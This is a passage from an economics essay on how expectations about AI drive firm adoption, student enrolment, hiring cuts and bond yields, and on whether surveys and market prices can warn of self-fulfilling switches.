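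Other surveys asked more directly about pressure, though consultancies that advise companies on AI ran several of them. The World Economic Forum (2026) reported a Boston Consulting Group survey in which only 6 per cent of companies planned to reduce their investment if AI failed to pay off in 2026, and half of chief executives thought their jobs depended on getting AI right that year. Business Report's *Survey finds a growing gap between AI enthusiasm and performance* describes a survey in which nearly seven in ten chief executives planned to spend more on AI in 2026, although fewer than half said their current projects had earned back their costs. Most institutional investors expected AI to pay off soon, while most heads of large companies expected to wait longer. An executive who privately expects slow returns therefore still has a reason to appear active on AI. *AI Washing and the Erosion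 of Digital Legitimacy* (2026) argues that such expectations lead many firms to claim AI capabilities they may not have.

Some evidence suggests that firms also respond to fundamentals. *How Organizations Use AI* (2026) links public companies to the dates they first bought OpenAI's business product. Companies that had invested more in research per employee were more likely to buy it, even when the sample excluded technology firms and other research-heavy firms. This fits the idea that firms adopt AI where they can use it well, although research-heavy firms may also follow technology fashions more closely. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) finds that adoption among the largest listed American companies more than quadrupled from 5 per cent in 2022. Effects on profit appeared among companies that had built AI deeply into their work, and followed a J-curve, with profits dipping before they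 rose. There was little effect on productivity.

Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, reports a more favourable survey from 2025. Three in four leaders of large American companies said their AI investments had earned positive returns, and more than 70 per cent of executives were introducing measures of those returns. Both results could be right, because Yotzov and colleagues also covered smaller firms and asked about sales per employee across the whole company. Neither survey compared similar firms with and without AI, and leaders who chose to invest have a reason to report success.

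These results make it unlikely that AI adoption is only a fashion, but they don't show how much of it is fashion. A better test would be to follow firms after disappointing results and compare those whose investors were watching with those whose weren't. AI has also improved a lot since the executives answered these questions, so measured returns may have risen.

### A fashion that lasted a few months

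One AI practice, known as tokenmaxxing, has already come and gone. It started in early 2026 with the news that Meta ranked its employees by their use of tokens (the small pieces of text that AI models process and companies pay for). According to LeadDev, a publication for software managers, Amazon, OpenAI and others soon had rankings of their own.

In May, Fortune (2026) reported that Amazon employees were giving AI trivial tasks to climb the ranking. By July, Meta and Amazon had scrapped their tracking, according to Fortune. The Next Web's *The tokenmaxxing era is over. Now companies are ‘tokenminimizing’* reports that Uber had used up its AI coding budget for the year by April, and then limited each employee to $1,500 a month per tool. Walmart also set a cap, but Databricks, a data company, still gave its engineers an unlimited budget.

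IBM's *What is tokenmaxxing?* traces the trend partly to the lack of tested ways to measure what AI achieves, the condition under which Rosenkopf and Abrahamson expect bandwagons. The trend's end fits a cascade less well, since companies could see the cost in their own bills and didn't need to infer it from what others did. They also kept using AI, but abandoned the belief that more use is always better.

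### Would a bandwagon slow down first?

A gradual bandwagon can produce critical slowing down for the same reason as the earlier model of firms with different costs. Imagine thousands of firms that reconsider AI once a year on average and can drop it as well as adopt it. The losses they expect follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.2, and the pressure on each firm equals the share of firms that use AI. As AI improves, the average expected loss falls:

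| Average expected loss | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.36 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of firms using AI | 1% | 3% | 8% |
| Recovery rate, per year | 0.90 | 0.63 | 0.23 |
| Autocorrelation of yearly observations | 0.40 | 0.53 | 0.79 |

When the average loss falls below about 0.355, the low equilibrium disappears in a fold, and adoption rises from 12 per cent to more than 99 per cent. An analyst with a long enough record could detect this in advance, because these firms respond to how many others have already adopted, not to how many will. The warning statistics would be useless if firms never gave up AI once they had it, because there would be no recoveries to measure. They would also be useless in a group of ten firms, where one manager's opinion can decide whether two firms adopt or all ten do.

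A cascade gives no such warning. It can start with the second purchase, when there is hardly any record to analyse. Once it is under way, every insurer buys, so the variance of their choices stays at zero until the day a public report breaks the cascade.

The pilot results would be far more informative than the purchases. About 30 per cent of insurers in a correct cascade buy a system that failed their own pilot, compared with about 70 per cent in a mistaken one, so an analyst who could see a few dozen pilot results could usually tell which kind of cascade it was.

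## Students, workers and employers who act ahead of automation

Companies took up tokenmaxxing and dropped it within months, but a choice of skill to learn takes much longer to undo. Students who expect AI to take over a job may train for something else. If enough of them do, employers run short of qualified people and automate because they can't hire, so the students' expectation comes true. In Park and colleagues' model, people lose a skill because they stop using it, whereas these students never learn it.

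### A trade that loses its students

Suppose a country has 1,000 qualified claims handlers. Training takes four years, 50 students start each year, and 5 per cent of handlers leave each year, so the total stays constant. Handlers earn 60 a year, the same as people in comparable jobs. AI could do a handler's work for 45 a year, but installing it costs 300 per post, which adds 30 a year in interest at 10 per cent. The total of 75 a year is more than a handler's wage. Insurers share one claims system, so they would all switch together.

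In year 0, most school-leavers become convinced that AI will soon take over, and only 10 start training. Pay rises by 1.5 per cent for every 1 per cent shortfall in handlers.

| Year | New students | Students in training | Qualified handlers | Yearly pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 50 | 200 | 1,000 | 60 |
| 0 | 10 | 160 | 1,000 | 60 |
| 3 | 10 | 40 | 1,000 | 60 |
| 4 | 10 | 40 | 960 | 64 |
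| 6 | 10 | 40 | 886 | 70 |
| 8 | 10 | 40 | 819 | 76 |

In year 8 a handler costs more than 75, so the insurers install the AI, although it is no better or cheaper than it was in year 0. Once they have paid for the installation, running it costs only 45, so they will never again pay a handler more than 45.

The students who stayed away were right to do so. Someone who started training in year 0 anyway would earn about 34 more over her first four years of work than in another job, then 15 less every year until she retrained. But if students had expected the trade to survive, 50 would have started each year, pay would have stayed at 60, and the insurers would have had no reason to switch, so both outcomes are equilibria.

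The workforce gives little early warning. It stays at exactly 1,000 until year 3, and its average experience rises from year 4 because so few beginners arrive. Entry falls by 80 per cent in year 0, four years before the workforce shrinks and eight years before the switch. The total number of students, which is often easier to find, falls by only 20 per cent that year. Slowing down would not have predicted the fall in entry, because students changed their minds, but the low entry afterwards is a warning that the workforce will shrink and the switch will follow.

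### Do students look ahead?

The example assumes that students care about future pay. Freeman (1976), in *A Cobweb Model of the Supply and Starting Salary of New Engineers*, described students who follow current pay instead. The National Academy of Engineering's *Understanding the Educational and Career Pathways of Engineers* (2018) illustrates this with the founding of NASA in 1958. Demand for engineers jumped, but training new ones took four years, so pay rose and attracted more students. When they graduated, there were too many engineers and pay fell. Enrolment then dropped, which led to another shortage four years later. Economists call this a cobweb because of the pattern it makes on a graph of supply and demand.

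Ryoo and Rosen (2004), in *The Engineering Labor Market*, found that engineering enrolment is highly sensitive to career prospects, and that a model in which students partly forecast demand fits the data reasonably well. The National Academies' *Neglected Margins of Adjustment* describes an earlier version of their paper, which compared models where students consider future pay, past pay, a mixture of the two, or only current pay. Ryoo and Rosen concluded that students look ahead. For example, fewer first-year students choose engineering when many others are already enrolled, because they expect more competition at graduation.

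Other studies support the cobweb model. Syverson extended Freeman's model to 1986 in a thesis and found that it tracked engineering enrolment accurately. *Are Graduate Students Rational?* (Blume-Kohout and Clack, 2013) examined American doctoral programmes in biomedical science between 1999 and 2010. A 1 per cent rise in scientists' current relative pay was associated with a rise of about 3.4 per cent in new enrolments, and each extra place funded by the National Institutes of Health added about one student. These programmes often take six years or more, so current pay is a poor guide to pay at graduation. But the study had only about a dozen yearly observations, and students may have responded to the funding simply because it paid for their studies.

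Both models can fit the same history because current pay is often a reasonable forecast of future pay. Their predictions differ most when people expect a change that has not yet affected pay, as with AI. Students who follow current pay would keep enrolling until AI had lowered it, while those who look ahead could leave years earlier.

The length of training also matters. QuantEcon's *Rosen Schooling Model*, a programming lesson based on Ryoo and Rosen's work, shows that what a student gains from a temporary rise in pay is proportional to

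(βρ)^k,

where k is the number of years of training, ρ is the fraction of the rise that remains after each year, and β discounts the future. With ρ at 0.8 and a discount rate of 5 per cent, this is 0.34 for a four-year course and 0.07 for a ten-year one, so people hardly respond to temporary shortages in jobs that take a decade to learn. A threat from AI works the other way, because people expect it to grow. If they think AI will take over a job in ten years, a four-year course still leaves six years of work, but ten years of training leaves none.

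Looking ahead does not by itself make a collapse more likely. In Ryoo and Rosen's model, each additional engineer lowers the others' pay, so a student who expects others to stay away has a reason to enrol. This is the opposite of strategic complementarity, and it makes enrolment more stable than in a cobweb model. The claims handlers' trade collapses only because employers respond to the shortage by switching to automation and won't switch back.

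Expectations about AI can also encourage people to learn. *AI Investment and Economic Growth* (Suzusho, 2026) models workers whose skills make AI more productive. Workers study more if they expect firms to invest in AI, and firms invest if they expect workers to be skilled. For some parameter values the model has two self-fulfilling equilibria, but here people learn less when they expect *less* AI. Whether a forecast of rapid progress raises or lowers enrolment in a course therefore depends on whether students expect AI to replace the skill or require it.

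### Falling enrolment in computing

According to the National Student Clearinghouse Research Center's *Preliminary Fall Enrollment Trends* (2026), enrolment in computer and information science in the United States fell in the autumn of 2026 by 12.4 per cent at four-year institutions, 12.3 per cent at two-year institutions and 10.4 per cent among graduate students. Total enrolment rose by 0.2 per cent, and enrolment in health subjects grew at every level. These figures are preliminary, and the final ones are due in January.

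The National Student Clearinghouse's *The Changing Landscape of Postsecondary Education* (2026) reports an 8.1 per cent fall among four-year undergraduates in 2025, to about 606,000 students. This was at least the second year of decline.

These figures count all enrolled students, so the number of new entrants has probably fallen by a larger percentage. If the four year groups were equal before 2025 and nobody changed subject after starting, the two falls of 8.1 and 12.4 per cent would mean that new entrants had dropped by about 46 per cent. The true drop is probably smaller, since some of the decline must come from students who switched to another subject.

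It is harder to show that students left computing because of what they expect AI to do. Michigan Public (2026) reports that a drop in international students, after federal policies disrupted the visa process, also contributed to the decline, mainly in master's programmes. Matthew Holsapple of the Clearinghouse also sees an influence from AI. But computing had expanded for years, and a cobweb cycle would produce a decline after such a boom even without AI. MarketWatch's *Colleges raced to build massive computer-science departments* (2026) describes colleges building up their departments during the boom.

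Students can also see that graduates are already struggling to find work. CareerForce, a Minnesota state agency, cites an estimate by the investment firm SignalFire that the largest technology companies have cut their hiring of new graduates by more than half since 2019. A student who considered only current conditions would also avoid computing. A survey that asked students what they expected programmers to earn in five years, and then recorded what they chose to study, would be better evidence than enrolment totals.

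### Jobs that employers never filled

Employers can act early too, and hiring fewer people is the least noticeable way to do it. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports on a study by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, which found that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than expected from its growth before the pandemic. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The study attributes the gap to less hiring rather than layoffs.

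The researchers caution that higher interest rates and excessive hiring during the pandemic may explain part of the gap. The timing supports this, since white-collar employment began to fall only months after ChatGPT appeared, when interest rates had risen sharply but AI could do little office work unaided. But in industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of job postings in the year to June 2026 was 3 to 8 per cent below its 2021–2026 average, while it hardly changed across the wider economy. Interest rates alone would not obviously produce that difference, though these industries may also have hired too many beginners in 2021 and 2022.

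The Atlanta Fed (2026) cites a similar finding by the ADP Research Institute that employment growth in jobs exposed to AI has weakened for younger workers but held up better for experienced ones. *Entry-level jobs were actually secret apprenticeships all along*, by former Philadelphia Fed president Harker (2026), describes the risk in such a pattern. Junior staff used to cover part of the cost of their training by doing routine work, and Harker argues that AI has cut this subsidy. A firm that gives this work to AI may save money now but have fewer experienced people later.

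The evidence for a decline in entry-level hiring is mixed. In March 2026, the Federal Reserve (2026) found no evidence so far that AI adoption had reduced job postings, though total postings can hold steady while the share for beginners falls. Strada, an education non-profit, surveyed nearly 1,500 executives and senior hiring managers that spring. Among employers that had at least explored AI, 46 per cent said they had increased entry-level hiring in 2025 and 13 per cent said they had reduced it, according to the Kentucky Chamber's *New Report Examines How AI Is Reshaping Entry-Level Hiring* (2026). These are percentages of employers, so a few very large firms could still have cut more jobs than many small ones added.

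### Cuts made in advance

Surveys of planned job cuts record firms' expectations, many of which have been wrong. In McKinsey's *AI job losses fall short of forecasts*, 32 per cent of respondents in 2025 expected AI to reduce their organisation's headcount over the next year. A year later, only 14 per cent reported a reduction, yet 39 per cent expected one over the following year.

Planned job cuts also tend to be smaller than the number of firms planning them suggests. *CFOs admit privately that AI layoffs will be 9x higher this year* (Angelo, 2026) describes a survey of 750 American chief financial officers, 44 per cent of whom planned some job cuts related to AI. The researchers estimated that these cuts would amount to about 502,000 jobs across the economy in 2026, or 0.4 per cent of the total, compared with about 55,000 layoffs that employers attributed to AI in 2025. The executives also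 thought AI had raised productivity by more than their results showed, which the researchers attributed to a delay before the gains reach revenue. Some firms may therefore be cutting jobs because of productivity gains before those gains show up in their results.

A firm that blames AI for job cuts may have other motives. The Tom's Hardware article *Executives are cutting jobs for an AI future that hasn't fully arrived* raises the possibility that companies use AI as an excuse, since investors may prefer a story about technology to one about weak sales. In a survey reported by Allwork.Space, 59 per cent of companies that had reduced staff in 2025 mentioned falling revenue, and AI was the third most common reason. The New York Fed found that firms overwhelmingly intend to retrain workers rather than fire them as they adopt AI.

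To tell anticipation from displacement, researchers would need to know what work AI was doing in each firm when hiring fell. If AI had already taken over the work, records of its use should show this, and output should stay steady with fewer staff. If managers were acting on a forecast, hiring would fall before the AI arrived, and the remaining staff would have more to do in the meantime. None of these surveys links hiring to such records. The distinction matters for warnings because a firm that acts on a forecast can start hiring again if the forecast changes.

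### Radiologists after 2016

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists, because within five years, or perhaps ten, AI would read scans better than they could. Soon afterwards, Gong and colleagues surveyed 322 Canadian medical students and found that about one in six of those who would otherwise have made radiology their first choice had ruled it out because of AI.

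The number of trainees rose anyway. Deena Mousa reported in the magazine Works in Progress in 2025 that American programmes offered a record 1,208 places that year, 4 per cent more than the year before. Radiologists earned $520,000 on average, 48 per cent more than in 2015, and hospitals had more unfilled posts than ever. Hinton told the New York Times in 2025 that the forecast had been too broad and wrong about the timing, but not about the direction.

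The loop did not start partly because hospitals continued to need more scans read, and reading them is only part of a radiologist's job. Hospitals also decide how many trainees to take, and more doctors usually apply than there are places. When one doctor chooses another specialty, someone else takes the place, so a loss of interest can change who trains without changing how many do. A computing course that admits everyone who qualifies has no such queue, so a loss of interest can reduce the number of students it trains.

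American radiologists train for five years after medical school. If hospitals had stopped taking trainees in 2017, the last ones would have finished in about 2021, and patients would have faced a growing shortage of radiologists while AI still needed people to check its work. But radiology is only one case, and people remember it because the 2016 forecast was wrong. AI has improved greatly since then, so a similar forecast today might be right.

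### How shortages could bring people back

Higher pay should eventually attract students again, but they may arrive too late. In the claims handlers' trade, the insurers keep their staff in year 8 only if at least 25 students start training in year 4. The shortage first becomes visible that year, when pay has risen by just 6 per cent. If students responded as strongly to current pay as Blume-Kohout and Clack estimate for biomedical science, 12 would start instead of 10. Even 500 students starting in year 5 would make no difference, because they would graduate after the switch.

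Employers can ease a shortage faster by persuading older staff to delay retirement, retraining people from related jobs, or recruiting abroad. The National Academy of Engineering says recruiting abroad can change the number of engineers within a year. In the example, recruiting about 15 foreign handlers in year 8 and 32 in each later year would keep pay below the level at which insurers switch. This would work only if students in other countries had not abandoned the trade because of the same forecast. The longer a shortage lasts, the harder it becomes to train replacements, because colleges close courses and fewer experienced people are left to teach.

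Governments could subsidise training, but Ryoo and Rosen consider it a mistake to build up technical talent ahead of demand unless policymakers know more about the future than students and employers do. The case for government support is stronger when a trade has two equilibria, because students may then stay away only because they expect others to. A guarantee that anyone who trained as a claims handler would earn at least 60 a year could bring all 50 students back. Like deposit insurance, the guarantee would cost nothing if students believed it, because the insurers would then have no reason to switch to AI. But if the full cost of AI later fell below 60, the government would have to support people in a trade that nobody needed.

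## Market prices and forecasts as warnings

When students and employers act on forecasts of AI, employment figures may show little effect for years. Investors with the same forecasts can trade immediately, so bond or currency prices may reflect a change in expectations before anyone works differently.

### Reading a forecast from a price

Suppose a government promises to keep its currency steady against the German mark. Three-month loans pay 10 per cent a year in its currency and 8 per cent in marks, a difference of half a percentage point over three months. Investors who are equally happy to hold either currency must expect to lose about that much on the exchange rate. If they think a devaluation would be 10 per cent, they put its chance at 5 per cent, because 0.05 × 10 = 0.5. If they think it would be 5 per cent, they put its chance at 10 per cent. The interest rate gap gives only the probability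 multiplied by the size, so an analyst has to assume one to work out the other.

A currency that trades within a band can also move without a devaluation. If this one is near the bottom of its band, investors may expect it to rise by 0.5 per cent as long as the band survives. They would earn 0.5 per cent from interest and another 0.5 per cent from the rise, so they must expect to lose about 1 per cent through devaluation. The implied chance of a 10 per cent devaluation doubles to 10 per cent. Economists call this correction for expected movement within the band drift adjustment.

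The same risk has a much larger effect on interest rates when it is concentrated in a few days. Svensson (1993), in *Fixed Exchange Rates as a Means to Price Stability*, calculates that a 10 per cent devaluation that is sure to happen within a week corresponds to an interest gap of 520 per cent a year. Even the 500 per cent rate that Sweden used against speculators in September 1992 would not quite have compensated investors for such a devaluation.

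Prediction markets give a more direct estimate of an event's probability. Traders buy contracts that pay 1 if the event happens and nothing if it doesn't, so a price of 0.30 implies a chance of about 30 per cent. If the contract pays out in two years and a savings account earns 4 per cent a year, the implied chance is closer to 32 per cent, because buyers give up that interest.

### What interest rates showed in 1992

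Rose and Svensson (1994), in *European exchange rate credibility before the fall*, tested whether investors had expected the crisis in the European Exchange Rate Mechanism (ERM). They used daily data from the start of the system and found few signs of trouble before late August 1992, about three weeks before sterling left.

Svensson describes when investors began to expect devaluations of the six currencies that had been in the ERM with the mark from the beginning, a group that does not include sterling. In the spring of 1992, the expected devaluations were too small to distinguish from zero. They became significant for the Italian lira in July, but not until well into August for the others. Neither the Danish vote against the Maastricht treaty in June nor several economists' published warnings had alarmed investors in most of these currencies.

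Interest rates gave better warning outside the ERM. Investors had expected Finland and Sweden to devalue for some time before both countries gave up their fixed rates that autumn. But in the spring they had expected no devaluation in Norway, which let its currency float in December.

A widespread fear of devaluation would have been easy to see in interest rates. If investors had given a 10 per cent devaluation a 20 per cent chance within three months, they would have wanted about 8 percentage points of extra interest a year. A 1 per cent chance would have added only 0.4 points, which an analyst could easily miss. The calm rates therefore suggest that few investors expected an attack, but they do not show that an attack was impossible. Svensson makes a related point about models with two equilibria, in which an unanticipated crisis is one that investors had given zero probability.

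Some investors may also have kept the interest gap small because they expected to get out before a devaluation. Many had borrowed marks at low rates and lent the money in lira or Swedish kronor. They later told interviewers they had thought they could protect themselves if a devaluation looked imminent, while central banks were still supporting the currency. Like the traders who keep an overpriced share because they hope to sell before the crash, they had little reason to demand compensation for a loss they expected to avoid.

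These results show a limit of prices as warnings of a switch driven by expectations. If insurers change their minds about AI on the day of a speech, stock prices will probably change that day, not the month before. But an industry takes much longer to change than a currency. In Banerjee and Wang's automation cascade, about 15 months pass before the share of firms with full teams falls below the tipping share. The stock price of a company that recruits office staff could fall on the first day, which would give a government more than a year to respond.

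### Why AI should raise interest rates

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, propose using long-term real interest rates (rates adjusted for inflation) to measure what investors expect from AI. They reason that people save to have more to spend later, so people have less reason to save if they expect AI to make them much richer, and no reason if they expect it to kill everyone. In both cases, borrowers have to offer higher interest to attract lenders.

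For expected growth, the simplest version of their argument is

r = ρ + g/σ,

where r is the real interest rate, g is the growth of consumption and ρ measures how much people prefer spending now to spending later. The risk of extinction also raises ρ. The last term, σ, measures how willing people are to let their spending vary over time. With σ = 1 and ρ = 1 per cent, growth of 1 per cent gives an interest rate of 2 per cent. Growth of 30 per cent, which Chow and colleagues use to define transformative AI that goes well, gives 31 per cent. If σ is 2, the top of the usual range, the rate is still 16 per cent.

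In their original post, Chow and colleagues observed that 30- to 50-year real interest rates were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely in that time or markets were badly underestimating it. By March 2026, interest rates had still not risen to match Silicon Valley's hopes for growth, a puzzle Halperin discussed that month in the Mercatus Center interview *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026).

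But low rates are also compatible with a fairly large chance of transformative AI. Suppose growth either stays at 1 per cent or jumps to 30 per cent after 20 years. With the values above, a promise of 1 unit in 30 years is worth 0.55 today if growth stays slow and 0.03 if it jumps. An investor who is unsure will pay the average of these two values, weighted by the probability of each outcome, and most of that average comes from the slow-growth case.

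| Chance that growth jumps after 20 years | 0% | 10% | 50% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30-year real interest rate | 2.0% | 2.3% | 4.1% | 8.3% | 11.7% |

A 10 per cent chance of extinction within the 30 years would also raise the rate by only about a third of a percentage point. Interest rates can therefore show that investors are not confident of transformative AI, but rate changes caused by ordinary economic news could easily mask the effect of a 10 per cent chance.

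Chow and colleagues support the link to growth with data on inflation-linked bonds, which pay a fixed return after inflation. In the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, higher real rates tended to come before faster growth. They acknowledge that these observations overlap, since ten-year periods that start a year apart share nine years. The data also include no growth near 30 per cent a year.

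They also describe cases where the link would fail. Growth might not reduce the desire to save if people cared only about how their spending compared with their neighbours', or if new products kept giving them good uses for extra money. Greater uncertainty lowers interest rates, because people save more to protect themselves.

Unequal gains could reverse the link between growth and interest rates. In Maresca's model, summarised in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), AI raises growth from 2 to 11 per cent, yet the interest rate on safe loans falls to nearly zero. Andrews and Farboodi explain in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2026) that rates can fall this way if AI shifts wealth towards people who own riskier assets. The people whose saving determines the price of safe bonds may then expect to become poorer, so they save more.

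### Bond yields around new models

Andrews and Farboodi studied US government bond yields around 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. A bond's yield is the return a buyer earns by holding it until it matures. Yields fell around the releases, by more than a tenth of a percentage point on average for some bonds, and stayed lower for about six weeks.

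The calculation was repeated 5,000 times with random dates to check whether the fall could be due to chance. After a correction for testing many bonds at once, the fall was significant within 15 trading days on either side of a release (p = 0.039) but not within 30 (p = 0.132).

They then used Metaculus, a website where people forecast future events, to separate good news about AI progress from bad. In 17 cases, the median forecast for the arrival of general AI moved earlier around the release. Yields fell around these releases, and the fall was significant for both periods. In the other 13 cases, the forecast moved later and yields did not change significantly.

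The simple theory predicts the opposite, because faster progress should raise yields. Taken literally, the theory implies that each release lowered expected yearly growth by 0.049 percentage points, or the yearly chance of extinction or limitless abundance by 0.098 points. Over 30 releases, that would add up to a fall of 1.47 points in expected growth or 2.93 points in the yearly chance. Andrews and Farboodi find these numbers surprisingly large and consider other explanations.

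A fall in the risk of extinction can't be the whole explanation. Ordinary and inflation-linked bonds that mature on the same day would both be worthless after extinction, so a change in that risk alone wouldn't change their relative price. But the relative price did change for longer-term bonds.

Inequality of the kind in Maresca's model is another possibility. Wealthy people might also save much of what they gain from AI and lend it to the government. Lustig, Kung and Paron suggest in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* that growth from AI could make government debt safer. The evidence for this is weak because the price of insurance against an American default showed no strong pattern around the releases.

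Björkegren (2025), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, extended an earlier version of Andrews and Farboodi's study to include models with open weights, which anyone can download and run, for a total of 47 releases. Yields fell by about a tenth of a percentage point around closed models but rose by about as much around open ones, so the overall effect was close to zero. Unlike Andrews and Farboodi, he found no meaningful difference between releases that moved the Metaculus forecast earlier and those that moved it later.

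Björkegren suggests that investors may care who will profit from AI, or that open models encourage many firms to borrow for their own computers. The dates might also have coincided with other news. Investors may well be reacting to AI, but a fall in yields could mean slower growth, greater inequality or safer government debt, each of which would call for a different response.

### Forecasts without a market

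Metaculus has questions about AI itself, so its forecasts are easier to interpret than bond yields. One is whether AI will match human intelligence before 2040. According to Andrews and Farboodi, the forecast probability rose steeply from January to June 2022, months before ChatGPT was released, and again afterwards. By the autumn of 2023 it was consistently above 95 per cent.

The early rise is encouraging, but the question is now much less useful as a warning, because a forecast of 95 per cent has little room to rise, however fast AI improves. The question also doesn't cover what people will do with human-level AI. Fewer people have made forecasts on questions closer to that subject. By June 2026, only 144 people had forecast when the world economy would grow by more than 30 per cent in a year, compared with over 1,900 for the arrival of general AI.

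Such forecasts are also hard to judge by their record. If forecasters are reliable, about 70 of every 100 events they give a 70 per cent chance should happen. This can't be tested on a single event, and a forecast for 2040 may take years to settle. Andrews and Farboodi also expect Metaculus forecasts to change more slowly than financial prices, because Metaculus is not a betting market.

### When a regulator watches the price

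Even an accurate price can become hard to interpret when governments act on it. Bond, Goldstein and Prescott (2009), in *Market-Based Corrective Actions*, study regulators who use share prices to decide whether a bank needs help.

Suppose a sound bank is worth 80 and a weak one 60. The regulator wants to rescue only the weak bank, and a rescue would add 20 to the value of either. If investors know which bank is weak and expect the regulator to rescue it, they will pay 80 for it. Both banks then trade at 80, and the regulator can't tell them apart by price.

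No simple rule solves the problem. If the regulator rescues any bank that trades at 80, the sound bank will get help too, so investors will pay 100 for it. If the regulator rescues neither bank, the weak one will be worth only 60. But the regulator could tell from a price of 60 that the bank needs a rescue, and investors who expect one will pay 80 again. In the model, when the regulator has no other information, no price is consistent with what the regulator would do after seeing it. Bond and colleagues interpret this as a breakdown in trading.

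The regulator can avoid this problem if its own inspectors are accurate enough. If their estimates are always off by less than 10, half the value of a rescue, they will value the weak bank at between 50 and 70 and the sound one at between 70 and 90. The price narrows the possible values to 60 or 80, but the regulator still needs the inspection to tell which is right. When inspections are only just accurate enough, the regulator can still make too many rescues if it watches share prices, or too few if it watches the price of the bank's debt.

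A prediction market could help a regulator with poor information. If a contract pays 1 when the regulator rescues the bank, it will trade at 1 for the weak bank and 0 for the sound one. The regulator can then subtract the expected value of the rescue from the share price. This works only if everyone can verify whether a rescue took place.

Some evidence suggests that real prices behave this way. A 2001 study by DeYoung and colleagues, cited by Bond and colleagues, found that the debt of weaker banks rose in price after unexpectedly bad inspections, apparently because investors expected the regulator to make the banks fix their problems. The difficulty disappears if the regulator's action would make shares less valuable, as when it closes a bank and sells its assets cheaply, because a weak bank's share price then falls even further.

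In 1997, Bernanke and Woodford pointed out a similar problem in monetary policy. Suppose inflation will reach 5 per cent unless the central bank acts, and its target is 2 per cent. Forecasters who expect it to act will predict 2 per cent. If the bank relies on their forecast, it will see no need to act, and inflation will reach 5 per cent. But if forecasters anticipate this and predict 5 per cent, the bank will act and prove them wrong.

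Investors may also stop looking for information. *Government intervention and information aggregation* (Bond and Goldstein, 2014) shows that a government that learns from prices can reduce traders' incentive to act on what they know. For example, a trader who discovers that a bank is weak can profit by betting against it. But if the bet lowers the price enough to prompt a rescue, the price recovers and the trader loses money.

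A government could face the same difficulty with AI. Suppose it promised to support the training of claims handlers whenever shares in training companies fell sharply. Investors who trusted the promise would keep buying the shares, and the price might stay high even as students stopped applying. The number of applications would then be a better warning than the share price.

### Changes that prices leave out

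Many losses from AI would have no market price. One is the loss of human influence in gradual disempowerment, since no investor owns that influence. A company's shares may rise because it no longer needs its staff. If AI provides most of a government's tax revenue, the government's bonds may become safer while it has less reason to care what its citizens want.

Prices also depend on who is trading. Suppose everyone thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that AI will replace most office workers within five years, and a contract pays 100 if it does. Office workers might value money twice as much in that future as in any other, because they would have lost their jobs. They would pay up to 33 for the contract, ignoring interest. Shareholders who expected to become rich might value money only half as much in that future, so they would pay no more than 11. The same 20 per cent estimate could therefore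 produce a price of 11 or 33. If only a few people trade, the price may also change because one of them needs cash.

The problem is worse for a contract on human extinction. Even buyers who are sure extinction will happen would find the contract worthless, because nobody would be left to collect. Someone who expects extinction could instead take money now and promise to repay it if the world survives. This is an ordinary loan, so Chow and colleagues look at interest rates. But few people can borrow enough on those terms to influence the market.

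### Asking firms what they expect

Surveys can measure the expectations that matter most to the argument about slowing down, namely what firms expect other firms to do. An insurer deciding whether to delegate claims needs to know what other insurers will do, but share prices don't reveal what it expects of them. The European survey of firms' beliefs about AI included direct questions about such expectations.

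Surveys have weaknesses that markets don't. Managers lose nothing by answering carelessly, and most surveys are too infrequent to catch a sudden change of mind. Managers have also often been wrong when forecasting job cuts at their own firms.

Nor would it be enough to ask insurers what they expect. Before the speech in the original example, they would all have said that the others would stay at 15 per cent. A more useful survey would ask what each insurer would do if the others changed. In that example, the average answers might look like this:

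| If other insurers delegated | 15% | 30% | 40% | 60% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| This insurer would delegate | 15% | 24% | 40% | 68% | 80% |

The answers match the question at 15, 40 and 80 per cent, so these are the equilibria. Between 30 and 60 per cent, insurers respond more than one-for-one, which makes the equilibrium at 40 per cent unstable. An analyst could see from this that the industry might move to 80 per cent, even if the actual share had not changed for years and no insurer expected it to.

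The survey could not predict the date of the speech, and managers may not know how they would act in a situation they have never faced. Their answers would be more convincing if they could point to preparations, such as a trial of the AI system or a contract that lets them expand its use at short notice.

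## Warnings that change what they warn about

If an analyst published the survey of insurers, the insurers would read it too. Companies that had expected the industry to stay at 15 per cent would learn that their rivals were ready to go to 80 per cent. Some would hurry to sign contracts, and the warning could start the switch it described. Or a regulator might read the survey and limit how many claims a company may delegate. The switch would then never happen, and the analyst would seem to have been wrong.

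### Prophecies that fulfil or defeat themselves

In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, Merton (1948) defined such a prophecy as an initially false belief that leads people to act in ways that make it true. His main example is a sound bank that fails because a rumour starts a run on it. The failure then seems to confirm the rumour, so people go on making the same mistake. In a footnote, Merton mentioned the opposite, a "suicidal prophecy", which changes people's behaviour so much that it does not come true. A self-defeating warning is a prophecy of this kind, because it prompts someone to prevent the event.

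Merton's definition is hard to apply when there are two equilibria, because a forecast that the insurers will delegate 80 per cent of claims is neither true nor false before they decide. It is easier to ask whether a forecast matches what happens after people have read it.

### Forecasts that survive publication

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that accurate public forecasts of the economy are generally impossible because people react to them. Two papers from 1954 challenged this claim. Simon's *Bandwagon and Underdog Effects and the Possibility of Election Predictions* dealt with polls that sway voters, and Grunberg and Modigliani's *The Predictability of Social Events* dealt with price forecasts that sway producers. Both papers proved that if the outcome stays within limits and responds continuously to the forecast, at least one possible forecast would come true even if it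 were published.

Suppose a forecaster announces that a share p of firms will adopt AI, and the share that then adopts it is 0.3 + 0.5p. A forecast of 0.3 leads to adoption of 0.45, and a forecast of 0.9 leads to 0.75, so both are wrong. Only a forecast of 0.6 is correct, because it leads to adoption of 0.6.

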